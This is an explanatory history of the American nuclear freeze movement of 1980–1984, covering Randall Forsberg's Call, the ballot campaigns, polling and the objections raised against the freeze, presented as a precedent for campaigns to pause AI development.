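# The Nuclear Freeze Movement of 1980–1984 as a Precedent for AI Pause Campaigns

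## What did the nuclear freeze movement ask for?

The nuclear freeze movement was an American mass movement of the early 1980s. Its members wanted the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons at the same time, under an agreement each could verify. Its national organisation was the Nuclear Weapons Freeze Campaign (the Freeze Campaign). The proposal first went to voters in November 1980, in three state senate districts in western Massachusetts. In June 1982 about three-quarters of a million people marched for nuclear disarmament in New York, according to *Calling to Halt*, a history of the campaign. The House of Representatives passed a heavily amended freeze resolution in May 1983, but by the end of 1984 the movement had lost most of the public's attention. Campaigners for an AI pause, a halt to developing AI systems more capable than today's,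 now cite the movement because its members took a similar demand, that rivals stop together, from a four-page paper to a vote in Congress in three years.

### The arms race in 1979 and 1980

During the 1970s the United States and the Soviet Union tried to manage their rivalry by treaty. In June 1979 President Jimmy Carter and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed SALT II, the second agreement from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks. It limited each side's long-range missiles and bombers, but both governments could keep building their next generation of weapons within those limits.

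The treaty still needed the Senate's consent, but the full Senate never voted on it. In the autumn of 1979 the Senate Armed Services Committee, which had no jurisdiction over the treaty, voted unanimously against ratification. Cockburn and Ridgeway, in *The Freeze Movement Versus Reagan*, regard that vote as the most likely turning point towards a harder American line. Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan in late December, and in January 1980 Carter withdrew the treaty from consideration.

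Meanwhile, in December 1979, NATO's governments had agreed to station new American intermediate-range missiles in Western Europe. These Euromissiles, which included Pershing II ballistic missiles and ground-launched cruise missiles, were NATO's answer to the Soviet SS-20, which had three warheads and was far more accurate than the models it replaced. Carter also wanted military spending to rise by 3% a year after inflation. He backed the MX, a land-based missile whose ten warheads could each strike a different target, and in 1980 he issued Presidential Directive 59. According to Maar's *A Force to be Reckoned With*, the directive made limited nuclear war part of official policy.

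Many arms-control specialists worried about the accuracy of warheads. Inaccurate warheads are enough to deter an attack, because they can still destroy cities in retaliation. "Counterforce" warheads, which can hit missiles in their silos, are more dangerous in a crisis because a government that expects to lose its missiles has a reason to fire them first, or to fire on a warning that may be false. In Feiveson's account, both superpowers were to blame for this competition, and the American public demanded a freeze in response.

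The freeze movement began before Ronald Reagan was elected president. Randall Forsberg, who wrote the proposal, insisted in the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Randall Forsberg, 1987* (1987) that the movement started in the spring of 1980 and would have existed even if Carter had won. Reagan, the Republican candidate that year, had called SALT II "an act of appeasement" and campaigned for larger arsenals that would give the United States superiority over the Soviet Union. Forsberg granted that loose talk by Reagan's officials about surviving a nuclear war later strengthened the movement.

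### Why Forsberg chose one demand on both sides

Forsberg had come to the subject by accident. In 1968 she took a temporary job as a typist at the new Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. There, according to *Calling to Halt*, she learned that test-ban talks had broken down in 1963 because the Americans insisted on seven inspections a year and the Russians would accept only three. She wondered why they had not settled on five. She later studied military policy at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and founded a small research centre, the Institute for Defense and Disarmament Studies.

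In December 1979 Forsberg gave a ten-minute speech to a convention of about 600 peace activists. Their movement was small, and its demands ranged from cancelling a single weapon to total disarmament. She told them that this mixture confused the public. She thought people would not turn out to stop one missile or to pursue utopia, and that demands on the United States alone put them off. She proposed that every group unite behind a demand that was larger than one weapon, smaller than disarmament, and binding on the Soviets too. She also thought that facts about nuclear war alone left people in despair, and that a concrete first step would give them something to work for.

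Several of these groups were already promoting a unilateral moratorium by the United States. According to the historian Wittner's *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact*, Forsberg persuaded them to make it bilateral, arguing that most Americans would then agree with them. "It had to be simple, effective and bilateral in order to involve people," she said in Time's *Thinking About The Unthinkable*.

There was also a technical case against single-weapon campaigns. If a treaty stops one kind of missile, engineers and money can move to another, and freeze supporters expected the arms race to continue or even speed up among the weapons a partial agreement didn't cover.

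When activists met in Washington in March 1981 to plan a national strategy, some wanted the freeze for its own sake, while others, including Forsberg, saw it as a winnable first battle against militarism in general. The conference limited its demand to the freeze and left out the wider argument against militarism so as not to lose people who had never joined a protest.

### The Call, clause by clause

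Forsberg's institute and three religious peace organisations published the "Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race" in April 1980. In the first of its three core sentences, Forsberg wrote that "the United States and the Soviet Union should stop the nuclear arms race". She then asked both to adopt a "mutual freeze on the testing, production and deployment" of nuclear weapons, of missiles, and of new aircraft "designed primarily to deliver nuclear weapons". In the third, she called this an "essential, verifiable first step" towards a lower risk of war and smaller arsenals. Jeffrey Barlow, an analyst at the conservative Heritage Foundation, reprinted the three sentences to attack them in *The Hard Facts the Nuclear Freeze Ignores* (1982).

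The movement asked for a "mutual" freeze, which at first meant one between the two superpowers only; Forsberg left other nuclear states for a later stage. Some petitions were less clear about mutuality. In *Fallacies of the Freeze People*, the conservative activist Phyllis Schlafly attacked a passage that invited either government to begin with "unilateral" steps as a sign of "good faith". Those steps were meant to lead to a joint halt, but they let opponents describe the whole proposal as one-sided.

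The National Academies' *The Nuclear Freeze* gives the fullest description of what would stop, drawing on the Call and on Forsberg's November 1982 article in *Scientific American*. Both countries would stop making uranium-235 and plutonium for weapons, testing and assembling warheads, and testing, building or deploying missiles to carry them. They would also add no nuclear bombers. The ban on testing would end most improvement, since neither military could rely on an untested design. It would also slowly erode each side's confidence that its existing missiles could destroy the other's silos, which supporters considered a benefit. The ban on production would prevent a government from stockpiling weapons, secretly or openly, and fielding them all at once if the agreement broke down.

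Under the freeze, both sides could repair their existing weapons and replace worn-out ones with the same type. They could also replace submarines one for one, provided the new boats carried old missiles. Tritium, an ingredient of thermonuclear warheads, has a half-life of about 12 years, so a few reactors might have to keep running under safeguards to replenish the supply. Fighter aircraft and other systems that can carry either conventional or nuclear weapons were a harder case. Supporters offered several ways to handle them, including leaving the aircraft out and controlling only the warheads. The freeze did not cover non-nuclear air defences and anti-submarine forces.

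Supporters expected each side to check the other's compliance through satellites and other remote intelligence, the inspection methods that the International Atomic Energy Agency already used at civilian reactors, and some site visits. In *Bilateral nuclear-weapon freeze*, Forsberg argued that the halt had to be complete partly because a complete halt is easier to verify. Inspectors enforcing a ceiling must count missiles and argue over definitions, while under a total ban one new missile leaving a factory is evidence of a violation.

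The freeze was meant to lead to negotiated cuts. Forsberg also described the money a halt would save and how the two governments could spend it at home.

The proposed freeze differed from arms control, arms reduction, disarmament and a unilateral halt. SALT-style arms control sets limits but permits modernisation within them, which a freeze would have stopped. Arms reduction, the aim of the START talks that Reagan proposed in 1982, removes existing weapons, which a freeze alone would not have done. Disarmament means getting rid of nuclear weapons entirely, whereas a freeze would have left the two countries with the roughly 50,000 that Forsberg counted, but without the 20,000 more that they planned to build. The freeze was also meant to be mutual, unlike a unilateral halt, in which one country stops and hopes that the other follows. The American Friends Service Committee, a Quaker body that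 later co-published the Call, had proposed a unilateral halt.

The idea of a freeze was not new. President Eisenhower and the Soviet premier Nikolai Bulganin discussed a cutoff of fissile material for weapons in letters in the mid-1950s. In 1964 the United States formally proposed a partial freeze on the number and characteristics of strategic weapons, which the Soviet government refused because it would have kept the Soviet Union behind the United States. The US Senate passed a resolution in 1970 urging both countries to suspend work on strategic weapons, and Senator Mark Hatfield tried to add a freeze on deployments to SALT II in 1979. Forsberg's version was broader and, more importantly, she wrote it for town councils, garden clubs and school boards rather than for negotiators, as her predecessors had.

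### The objections, and how freeze supporters replied

On 31 March 1982 Reagan rejected an immediate freeze for much the same reason the Soviet Union had refused one in 1964. He said the Soviet Union had a "definite margin of superiority" that a freeze would make permanent. Barlow supplied numbers to support this position, including the following.

| Strategic forces, by Barlow's count in 1982 | United States | Soviet Union |
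|---|---|---|
| Land-based intercontinental missile launchers | 1,052 | 1,398 |
| Submarine missile launchers | 520 | 989 |
| Bombers, including medium-range aircraft | 376 | 835 |
| Warheads | about 9,000 | about 7,500 |
| Total weight the missiles could carry (million pounds) | 3.3 | 12.0 |

Which side was ahead depended largely on what was counted. Freeze supporters pointed to warheads. They also counted only intercontinental bombers, which put the United States well ahead in that category. A study for the Pentagon that Barlow cites in a footnote supports them on bombers, although it found a shift towards the Soviet Union on most of its 41 measures. Forsberg thought these counts didn't matter. She replied in the Texas Observer (1982) that each side's forces were partly vulnerable, but neither side could disarm the other by striking first: "This is a stable balance." That seems to me the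 best answer to the argument from numbers, since a Soviet lead in missile weight matters only if it lets the Soviet Union attack without ruinous retaliation.

*(Correction: the last sentence above is garbled. It should read: "This is the stronger reply, since a Soviet lead in missile weight matters only if it allows an attack without ruinous retaliation.")*

Some critics accepted that the two sides were equal in nuclear strength but still opposed the freeze. They argued that American land-based missiles were vulnerable, and that a freeze would forbid safer replacements while leaving Soviet engineers free to improve air defences and submarine hunting. Supporters answered that no foreseeable defence would stop a devastating retaliation. The House later added air defences to its resolution, which met part of the objection but made the proposed agreement harder to verify.

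The two camps also disagreed about warhead accuracy. A writer in Reason's *Nuclear Freeze?* (1982) objected that a freeze would halt the move to smaller, more precise warheads, so any war would kill more civilians. The Christian Science Monitor's *The best point about the freeze* presents the case that stopping such qualitative changes was the proposal's main merit. Both can be right, because precise warheads do less damage around the target but also make a first strike on silos more thinkable.

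The supporters' case was weakest on Europe. A freeze would have cancelled the Euromissiles and left in place some 600 Soviet intermediate-range missiles that could strike American allies. Supporters replied that Europe's security depended on the overall balance between the superpowers, but European governments would have had to take much of that on trust.

The administration argued that nobody could verify a ban on production. Barlow explained that a satellite cannot show how many warheads sit on a missile in its silo, or whether technicians have improved its guidance. Freeze supporters answered that a weapon leaves a trail of factories, test flights, training and support equipment, and that a few hidden warheads would matter little when each side had 20,000 to 30,000. This is a good answer for plutonium plants and large missiles, but it is less convincing for warhead assembly and for small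 weapons that can carry either nuclear or conventional warheads. On those, several analysts who had defended SALT's verification sided with the administration, because they feared that adequate inspections would be too intrusive for either government to accept.

Barlow's remaining argument was that a United States barred from building new weapons would have nothing to trade for Soviet concessions. The Soviet Union had accepted limits on missile defence in 1972, he wrote, to head off a superior American system, and had agreed to talks on European missiles only after NATO decided to deploy its own. One reply, in the magazine article *The Freeze Debate Heats Up*, is that a mutual freeze would take the same leverage from Moscow. That would make the bargaining more even, but it doesn't explain why either side would then make cuts, and the Call contained no mechanism to force them.

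Even some arms control advocates expected a freeze to take years to negotiate and to distract from SALT II, which was already signed. Freeze supporters pointed out that negotiators had settled many elements of a freeze in earlier talks.

### Four terms for the movement's later history

In one New York Times/CBS poll, 72% of respondents said they favoured a freeze, but the figures roughly reversed for a freeze that would lock in a Soviet advantage.

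*Salience* is how important people think an issue is compared with others, and pollsters often measure it by asking people to name the country's "most important problem". In western Massachusetts in 1980, according to Maar, the freeze passed in 30 of the 33 communities that Reagan carried. Many voters there evidently supported the freeze but did not base their choice of president on it.

*Co-optation* means taking over a movement's language, leaders or part of its demand in a way that reduces pressure for the rest of the demand. In the American Archive of Public Broadcasting interview, Forsberg recalled that activists feared members of Congress would pay lip service to the freeze and people would then stop working for it.

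In 1972 Anthony Downs described an *issue-attention cycle*, in which public concern over a problem rises quickly and then falls, often with the problem unsolved. National reporters ignored the freeze through 1981, by Forsberg's account, and covered it heavily from early 1982. By spring 1984 it was one of several arms-control proposals before Congress, and the American and Soviet governments were still building weapons.

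## How did the freeze spread from three Massachusetts districts to a national vote?

Voters in western Massachusetts were the first to consider a freeze. Randy Kehler, who put it before them, was working independently of Forsberg. He had spent 22 months in prison for refusing to cooperate with the Vietnam draft, and in 1980 he worked at the Traprock Peace Center, a local peace organisation. That summer and autumn he and other activists collected signatures at supermarkets and shopping centres, held house meetings, showed films and spoke in schools. Through their ballot question, voters could tell state officials to back a resolution calling on the president to offer the Soviet Union a mutual freeze. The question also called for moving money from nuclear weapons to civilian uses.

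The freeze question passed in November 1980 with 59% of the vote across three state senate districts. *Nuclear Anxieties, Then and Now* (Cortright, 2022) describes these as districts that Reagan carried, but he won only 33 of their 62 towns. The freeze passed in 59 towns, and Reagan carried all three that rejected it.

### Town meetings and a clearinghouse, 1981

In March 1981, sixteen towns in Vermont and New Hampshire passed freeze measures at their annual town meetings, where residents vote in person on local business, and asked their members of Congress to sponsor a resolution. One opponent cried, "There's no place in town meeting for politics!" For the next two years, opponents kept repeating the objection that ordinary voters had no business with nuclear strategy.

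The same month, activists founded the Freeze Campaign at a conference at Georgetown University. They adopted a four-phase strategy: show that the idea could win, build public support, press policymakers until there was a national debate, and make the freeze national policy. According to Cortright, they meant to spend several years on local organising before proposing legislation or approaching candidates. The campaign was small and loosely organised, with a few staff, an annual conference and a national committee of state and local organisers. Kehler became its national coordinator, and its clearinghouse was in St. Louis rather than Washington.

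Nick Seidita, in Southern California, had already heard about the Massachusetts vote. He and his wife Jo, who had worked on Eugene McCarthy's 1968 antiwar presidential campaign, wanted the same question on their state's ballot. They were told that California law did not allow a vote on national policy, but a lawyer friend helped them find a way around this. Their measure, Proposition 12, would require the governor to write to the president about the voters' wish for a freeze. Measures in Oregon, Arizona and Michigan took much the same form.

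The Seiditas needed more than 300,000 signatures and collected well over that, though *Calling to Halt* gives the total as half a million in one passage and more than 700,000 in another. Much of the money came from Harold Willens, a millionaire businessman who hired media consultants and direct-mail firms. Willens added wording on verification to reassure people who feared a one-sided halt. He also cut a line about spending the savings on social needs, because polls suggested it could reduce support by nearly ten points. He told Kehler, who had gone to prison over Vietnam, that the movement had to "scrap the 1960s retreads".

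### Spring 1982

A year after the votes in those first sixteen towns, 159 of 180 Vermont town meetings voted for the freeze. In Northfield it lost by one vote. A retired army colonel thought it "pretty silly for us to be advising the country on foreign policy", though he admitted the idea was appealing. National reporters covered the meetings, and within weeks Senators Edward Kennedy and Mark Hatfield announced a freeze resolution.

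From 18 to 25 April, Ground Zero, a group founded by Roger Molander, ran Ground Zero Week, a programme of local events meant to show people that their cities had no defence against a nuclear attack. Sponsors included the National Education Association, the United Auto Workers and the National Council of Churches. The group reached about a million people, largely in high schools and colleges, with debates, films and petitions. It also published a cheap paperback, *Nuclear War: What's in It for You?*, which set out four scenarios for a war and estimated the deaths. Some writers plausibly credit the week with increasing turnout at the June rally, but the evidence is little more than the order of events.

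On 12 June 1982, marchers walked from the United Nations to the Great Lawn in Central Park for a rally timed to coincide with a UN special session on disarmament. One demonstrator told the New York Times, "It's not just the hippies and crazies anymore. It's everybody." The marchers included Roman Catholic bishops, trade unionists, Second World War veterans and visitors from Japan, Zambia and the Soviet Union.

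Estimates of the crowd run from 750,000, in *Calling to Halt*, to more than a million. Cortright gives one million in his text, but a photo caption on the same page gives 750,000. Robert Weiner, who organised a freeze rally of some 30,000 people at the University of Massachusetts that October, claims more than a million in an opinion article for the Daily Hampshire Gazette. The lower figure is safer because the higher ones come from sympathetic writers looking back four decades later.

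Not everyone in the park was there because of the Freeze Campaign. Older groups, including the Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy (SANE) and Mobilization for Survival, organised the march and marched for disarmament in general. The campaign's own petitions are a better measure of its reach. In 1982 it delivered them to the American and Soviet missions to the UN with more than 2.3 million American signatures.

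### The ballots of autumn 1982

Wisconsin voted first, on 14 September, after its legislature put the question on the ballot. The yes vote was 75.8%, according to certified results reported by Ballotpedia, an online encyclopedia of American elections, in *Wisconsin International Nuclear Weapons Reduction Negotiations Advisory Question (September 1982)*. Nine more states voted on 2 November, and eight of them approved. Ballotpedia's *1982 ballot measures* has results for most of these. The table also covers the earlier votes, and all its percentages are shares in favour.

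| Place | Date | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Three state senate districts, western Massachusetts | November 1980 | Passed, 59% |
| Sixteen towns in Vermont and New Hampshire | March 1981 | Passed |
| Vermont town meetings | March 1982 | Passed in 159 of 180 |
| Wisconsin | 14 September 1982 | Passed, 75.8% |
| Massachusetts | 2 November 1982 | Passed, about 74% |
| New Jersey | 2 November 1982 | Passed, 66.0% |
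| Oregon | 2 November 1982 | Passed, 61.6% |
| Rhode Island | 2 November 1982 | Passed, 58.7% |
| North Dakota | 2 November 1982 | Passed, 58.4% |
| Montana | 2 November 1982 | Passed, about 57% |
| Michigan | 2 November 1982 | Passed, 56.6% |
| California | 2 November 1982 | Passed, 52.3% |
| Arizona | 2 November 1982 | Defeated, 41% to 45% |
| District of Columbia | 2 November 1982 | Passed by a wide margin |
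| Kearney, Nebraska | 2 November 1982 | Passed, 50.4% |
| Mesa County, Colorado | 2 November 1982 | Defeated, 47% in a partial count |
| Stone County, Arkansas | 2 November 1982 | Defeated, 40% |
| Izard County, Arkansas | 2 November 1982 | Defeated |

Three of these figures need a warning. The Massachusetts figure comes from Doug Barber, an organiser in Oregon, whom Matassa interviewed for a student newspaper in *Oregon awaits the freeze* (1982). Barber also gave New Jersey 76%, ten points more than the official count in Ballotpedia's *New Jersey Public Question No. 1 (1982)*. He seems to have been right about Massachusetts, though, since the combined returns for six counties in the Secretary of the Commonwealth of Massachusetts' *1982* come to 73%.

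Arizona's freeze initiative probably received about 41% of the vote. That figure comes from a Freeze Campaign press release, based on nearly all the vote, which Jagoda (1982) reported two days after the election in *Nuclear freeze referendum OK'd in eight states*. Ballotpedia's *Arizona Proposition 201, Peace Sunday and Nuclear Weapons Freeze Initiative (1982)* gives 45.1%, with 273,146 votes for and 331,985 against. But Ballotpedia lists exactly 331,985 votes against another Arizona proposition of the same day, on voter registration, so one of the two is probably a copying error. The freeze figure is the likelier mistake, because it makes the total about 605,000 when most other propositions on that ballot drew between 650,000 and 700,000. If the 273,146 votes in favour were 41% of the total, the total would be about 666,000, in line with the other propositions.

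The Montana figure has a similar problem. Ballotpedia's *List of Montana ballot measures* gives identical vote counts for the missile measure and one on beer and wine licences.

The tallies of places also conflict. Writers who say nine states voted are counting only November, while those who say ten, such as Cortright, include Wisconsin. Local totals are harder to settle because every city and county counted its own votes. The campaign claimed victories in 29 cities and counties in its release. Barber claimed 28 out of 30 and mentioned only the two Arkansas defeats, omitting Mesa County. The Orlando Sentinel put the number of places voting at 39, which matches Barber's 30 plus nine states. A later count has 37 cities and counties with three defeats. Weiner, citing a House committee, counts only 28 state and local ballots, of which 25 passed, and these figures are the hardest to reconcile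 with the others. Certified returns are the best source for the states. The campaign's release is the most useful for localities, because it named places that voted no even though its purpose was to announce a victory.

Cortright counts 17 state legislatures that endorsed the freeze, while Weiner counts 23 by November 1983. Weiner includes states where only one chamber had voted yes, which may explain much of the gap. Cortright also counts 800 town meetings.

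About 18 million people voted on the question that autumn, and 60% said yes. Roughly a third of the electorate had the chance to vote, which made it the largest single-issue referendum in American history. The vote was national only in a loose sense, because the United States has no national referendum and the wording varied from place to place. Massachusetts and Wisconsin voters backed a "moratorium and reduction" with the Soviet Union "and other nations". Ballotpedia's *Rhode Island Freeze on Production and Deployment of Nuclear Weapons, Proposal 10* gives a question closer to the Call. Ballotpedia's *North Dakota Limits on Nuclear Weapons Initiative, Measure 7 (1982)* describes a limit on weapons within that state, but the official text in the North Dakota Legislature's *Limits on Nuclear Weapons* provides for a message asking the president to negotiate.

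Two-fifths of the 18 million votes came from California, which approved the freeze by the narrowest margin of any state that passed it. Administration officials had toured the state to speak against the measure, and a small citizens' group had used federal broadcasting rules to air an advertisement with the actor Charlton Heston. California's campaign also had a bigger budget than the others. Willens's cuts to the wording may not have been necessary. New Jersey's question, which *The Nuclear Freeze Movement* reprints, proposed to spend the savings on "human needs and tax reduction" and won by 32 points. New Jersey had no opposition campaign on the scale of California's, so the comparison is only suggestive.

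### Why advisory votes built a movement

At most, these measures obliged a governor or state official to write a letter. That weakness helped the campaign, because a state legislator or cautious voter could say yes without giving anything up, and a local group could run a campaign with very little money. The Oregon campaign had four paid staff, two in Eugene and two in Portland, and relied on volunteers for the rest of its labour, many of whom came through churches and environmental organisations. One organiser in a small state said that volunteers had "substituted human labor and energy for a lack of financial capital".

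A ballot also gave local newspapers a reason to write about nuclear strategy, because it had a date, two sides and a result, and the people arguing were neighbours. The Daily Nebraskan, a student paper, could cover the nuclear arms race by reporting a close vote in Kearney. Before 1982, the national press was still ignoring the freeze, and local stories were most of the coverage organisers could get.

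Petition drives recruited people as well as persuading them, because volunteers who had to explain the freeze to strangers met those most likely to help. The resulting groups could then take up other work. In Omaha, the local chapter went on to petition against the MX missile, organise walks and run workshops for voters. After the November vote, Barber said, "We won the initiatives, but we didn't get the freeze," and described the next job as pressing for resolutions in Congress.

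Politicians probably paid most attention to where the yes votes came from. Barber pointed out that the areas that voted overwhelmingly for the freeze had also voted overwhelmingly for Reagan in 1980. Voters in solidly Republican Suffolk County, New York, approved it. The clearest case is Sudbury, Massachusetts, where the freeze won by 4,244 to 1,582, according to the Town of Sudbury's *State Elections*. On the same day, Ray Shamie, a Republican, narrowly outpolled Kennedy there for the Senate. More than a thousand of Shamie's 3,114 voters must have voted for the freeze, even if every other voter did.

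Support could shrink when a measure went beyond sending a letter. That day, only 37% of Colorado voters backed a fund to convert Rocky Flats, a nuclear weapons plant in the state, to other work. Contributions would have been voluntary, made through tax returns. The measure differed enough from a freeze resolution that its defeat doesn't prove Coloradans opposed a freeze, but no other state ballot measure came closer to a vote with local consequences for weapons production.

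### What the allies brought

The churches gave the movement respectability, which it needed because opponents were calling it a Soviet project. The National Council of Churches and most large Protestant denominations endorsed the freeze, as did the leaders of Black churches and many Jewish and Muslim leaders. Cortright regards religious groups as the movement's most important constituency. Religious groups also had congregations in towns with no peace group.

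Cortright considers the Catholic bishops the most influential religious body. Their 1983 pastoral letter, *The Challenge of Peace*, called for "immediate bilateral agreements to halt the testing, production and deployment" of new nuclear systems. This was close to Forsberg's wording, although the bishops did not formally endorse the freeze. The letter came out after the ballots, so it mattered more for the debate in Congress. Other Christians firmly opposed the freeze. Five days after the Central Park rally, the television preacher Jerry Falwell sent a fundraising letter promising a major campaign against the "freeze-niks".

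Physicians and scientists lent the campaign their authority. Physicians for Social Responsibility distributed *The Last Epidemic*, a documentary on what a nuclear explosion would do to the San Francisco area, and California's organisers showed it in schools, colleges and community halls while they gathered signatures. In November 1981 the Union of Concerned Scientists held teach-ins at about 150 schools. Owen Chamberlain, a Nobel laureate in physics, signed the official ballot argument for California's measure, the *Bilateral Nuclear Weapons Freeze Initiative* (1982).

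Former CIA director William Colby, former defence secretary Clark Clifford, and George Kennan, an architect of American Cold War policy, endorsed the Call. Their support made it harder to argue that only people ignorant of strategy could want a freeze.

Twenty-five of the country's largest trade unions also endorsed the freeze, but they brought in fewer working-class activists than one might expect. According to *Calling to Halt*, blue-collar workers were notably absent from both the American and the British movements, and Forsberg had wanted the campaign to be "very middle class". The campaign's economic argument may have had a wider reach than the unions did. In West Virginia the campaign blamed the state's poverty partly on military spending, and in Lincoln, Nebraska, it contrasted the weapons budget with cuts to farm programmes.

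Entertainers brought crowds and money. Bruce Springsteen, James Taylor and Linda Ronstadt played in Central Park. The same month, Bob Dylan, Joan Baez and others played at the Rose Bowl in Pasadena, drawing 85,000 people and raising a quarter of a million dollars. In North Carolina, home to large military bases, the basketball coach Dean Smith recorded television messages for the freeze. The campaign there collected 40,000 signatures and won over seven cities, and a statewide resolution passed the lower house but failed in the state senate by one vote.

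Jonathan Schell's *The Fate of the Earth* (1982) began as essays in the New Yorker and became a best-seller. Schell described the aftermath of a nuclear war in plain and graphic terms, and argued that it could be the extinction of humanity rather than an ordinary war with survivors, winners and a recovery. The book gave activists a direct answer to people who talked about surviving a nuclear war, including, by 1982, some in the government.

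### The campaign or the administration?

In the autumn of 1981, Reagan told reporters that he could imagine an exchange of tactical nuclear weapons against troops in the field without either superpower "pushing the button". His secretary of state, Alexander Haig, told members of Congress that if a conventional war broke out in Europe, the United States might fire a nuclear weapon "for demonstrative purposes". The administration also drew up a "crisis relocation" plan for cities to prepare for mass evacuation, and urged people to build shelters. Helmut Schmidt, the West German chancellor, called the Americans in charge "nuclear cowboys". Maar (2022), in *Freeze!*, argues that this open talk of winnable and survivable nuclear war helped the movement turn decades of private fear into public action.

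The order of events only partly supports Maar. Kehler won his ballot on the day Reagan was elected, and the first sixteen towns voted less than two months into Reagan's presidency. The remarks by Reagan and Haig and a year of organising both came between those votes and the Vermont landslide of March 1982, so the dates alone cannot separate their effects.

Europe is a better test because people there heard the same remarks but had no American ballot campaign. Membership of Britain's Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament rose from 9,000 in 1980 to more than 100,000 in 1985. When asked why they had joined, members often just said "Thatcher" or "Reagan". Hundreds of thousands marched in Bonn, Rome and Amsterdam in 1981 and 1982. Europeans had their own reason to protest, since the Euromissiles would be based near their homes, but protest on that scale without a freeze petition suggests that fear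 of war would have produced a large American movement of some kind.

Because Kehler and Forsberg had a tested question and a network of local groups before most Americans were frightened, people alarmed in 1982 could act through town meetings and ballots, where Reagan voters could join in. But the administration did more than the campaign to make the freeze spread so quickly. Some organisers thought so at the time. Brian Coyne, who ran the freeze campaign in Nebraska and had every reason to credit it, told Jagoda that the old ban-the-bomb movement had resurfaced in 1982 because of the government's new five-year defence plan.

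## How many Americans supported the freeze, and how much did it matter to them?

According to Wittner, an average of 72% of Americans supported a freeze and 20% opposed it in five national polls in 1983, almost the same as in six polls in 1982. Opinion barely changed while marchers filled Central Park, ten states voted on the question, the House debated a resolution, and Reagan and his officials campaigned against the idea, so most people had probably made up their minds early.

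### What people were agreeing to

The high figures are for a freeze by both countries. Answers changed when pollsters added conditions. In the New York Times/CBS poll, the result roughly reversed when the freeze would lock in a Soviet advantage. The film historian Overpeck (2012), in *Remember! it's Only a Movie!*, cites 1982 polls in which as many as eight in ten people supported a freeze and about as many suspected that the Soviet government would not honour one. If both figures came from the same sample, at least six in ten respondents must have held both views.

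Those views are compatible. Forsberg had called for a "verifiable" freeze, and someone who expects the Soviets to cheat can still want a treaty that would catch them. The question about a Soviet advantage tested something else, because people had to accept Reagan's description of the balance before answering. The reversal does not make the 72% insincere, but it means opponents did not need to attack the idea of a mutual halt. They only had to persuade people that this particular halt would leave the Soviet Union ahead.

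The autumn ballots are a rough measure of how far such persuasion could go. Sixty per cent of voters said yes, 12 points below the polls. In California, where the opposition was best organised, 52% did. Some of the 12-point gap may exist only because midterm voters differ from poll respondents.

By 1984 pollsters were also finding a wider wish for negotiation. In *The Public Mood*, published in Foreign Affairs, Yankelovich and Doble (1984) reviewed the surveys and concluded that Americans now thought their country could neither win nor survive a nuclear war. Most still opposed communism, but they no longer saw the Soviets in black and white and did not want to confront them. Yankelovich and Doble acknowledged that these opinions were contradictory, but thought the public was ready for more far-reaching arms control. Similarly, many respondents to a TIME (1984) poll published that January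 were anxious about war but not hostile to the Soviet people, and wanted Reagan to meet the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov. Reagan could satisfy these people by holding talks, without agreeing to a freeze.

### Many feared nuclear war, but few ranked it first

Fear of nuclear war was widespread before the national press noticed the freeze. According to Cortright, 70% of respondents in a September 1981 Gallup poll considered nuclear war a real possibility, and 30% rated the chances as "good" or "certain". Late that year, TIME found that 63% saw a real chance of nuclear war somewhere in the world within five years.

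Something can be a "real possibility" without being likely. The Bulwark's *The Day My Father Scared America* (2023) reports that 40% of respondents to a November 1983 Gallup poll thought a nuclear war was likely in the next ten years. In the same poll, 69% rated their own chance of surviving one as "poor", and 47% thought the Reagan administration had brought the country closer to war.

None of these questions required people to weigh nuclear war against their other worries. Gallup did so with its standard question, "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" People answered in their own words, and Gallup grouped the answers. In October 1982, about two weeks before the November ballots, 61% named unemployment and another 18% named the cost of living, inflation or taxes, according to the Sourcebook of Criminal Justice Statistics' *Attitudes toward the most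 important problem facing the country*. The following April, as the House was debating the freeze, the figures were 54% and 18%.

The Nation's *Freeze AI!* reports that 24% of Gallup's respondents named nuclear war as the country's most important problem in December 1983, nearly four times the share in July. The July share was therefore a little over 6%, only two months after the House passed its freeze resolution. At that point, roughly twelve Americans favoured a freeze for every one who thought nuclear war was the most important problem.

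In October 1983, the prominent pollster Patrick Caddell called the freeze "the most significant citizens' movement of the last century", based on the number of people it had activated. He may well have been right about its size, because a movement can be very large without showing up in a national survey. For example, the 2.3 million Americans who signed the campaign's petitions were about 1% of the population.

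The Nation says that nuclear war ranked first in the December survey, but the Sourcebook puts unemployment at 41% in October and 29% in February. Unless mentions of unemployment dropped sharply for one survey and then recovered, nuclear war came second. WHYY's *Looking back on 60 years of Americans’ biggest concerns*, a summary of Gallup's archive, also lists unemployment as the top problem in 1984. Gallup often combined nuclear war with other foreign worries when it published these results, so December's 24% may include people who feared war in general.

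The jump itself is probably real. It would be easy to miss in Gallup's long-run charts, because Gallup averages each year's surveys and combines war, terrorism, defence and foreign relations into one category.

### The Day After

The Nation attributes the jump to a television film, *The Day After*, which ABC broadcast on 20 November 1983. In the film, Soviet missiles strike Kansas City and the survivors gather in nearby Lawrence, Kansas, where many die of radiation sickness. Overpeck puts the audience at about 100 million, when the population was about 234 million. The film was on 62% of the television sets in use that evening. It drew more viewers than any previous television film, and among all programmes that year, only the last episode of the comedy *M\*A\*S\*H* had a larger audience.

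ABC, not the freeze movement, produced *The Day After*. Brandon Stoddard, who ran the network's film division, had the idea during the Carter administration, after seeing *The China Syndrome*, a thriller about an accident at a nuclear power plant. But the writer, Edward Hume, relied on the movement's literature, and his list of sources included *The Fate of the Earth* and the documentary *The Last Epidemic*. ABC insisted that the film was apolitical. No character expresses a political position, and the script never makes clear which country fired first.

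Activists still saw an opportunity in ABC's film. From late summer the Freeze Campaign, SANE and Physicians for Social Responsibility coordinated their plans for the broadcast, and bootleg copies circulated among local groups. Organisers sent out kits for viewing parties with neighbours and a manual that prepared inexperienced speakers for radio and television interviews. Members of Physicians for Social Responsibility appeared on more than 150 television and 100 radio programmes around the time of the broadcast. According to The Nation, a freeze activist led much of the film's publicity without ABC's knowledge. Janet Michaud of the Committee against Nuclear War told the New York Times that ABC was in effect spending $7 million to promote the cause.

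ABC's help was limited. The network refused to let a new group, the 800-NUCLEAR Project, advertise a free telephone number during the film or for 48 hours afterwards. Sponsors were wary too. ABC sold half-minute advertising slots for less than its asking price of $135,000, offered to put most of them before the film's attack scenes, and kept the list of buyers secret.

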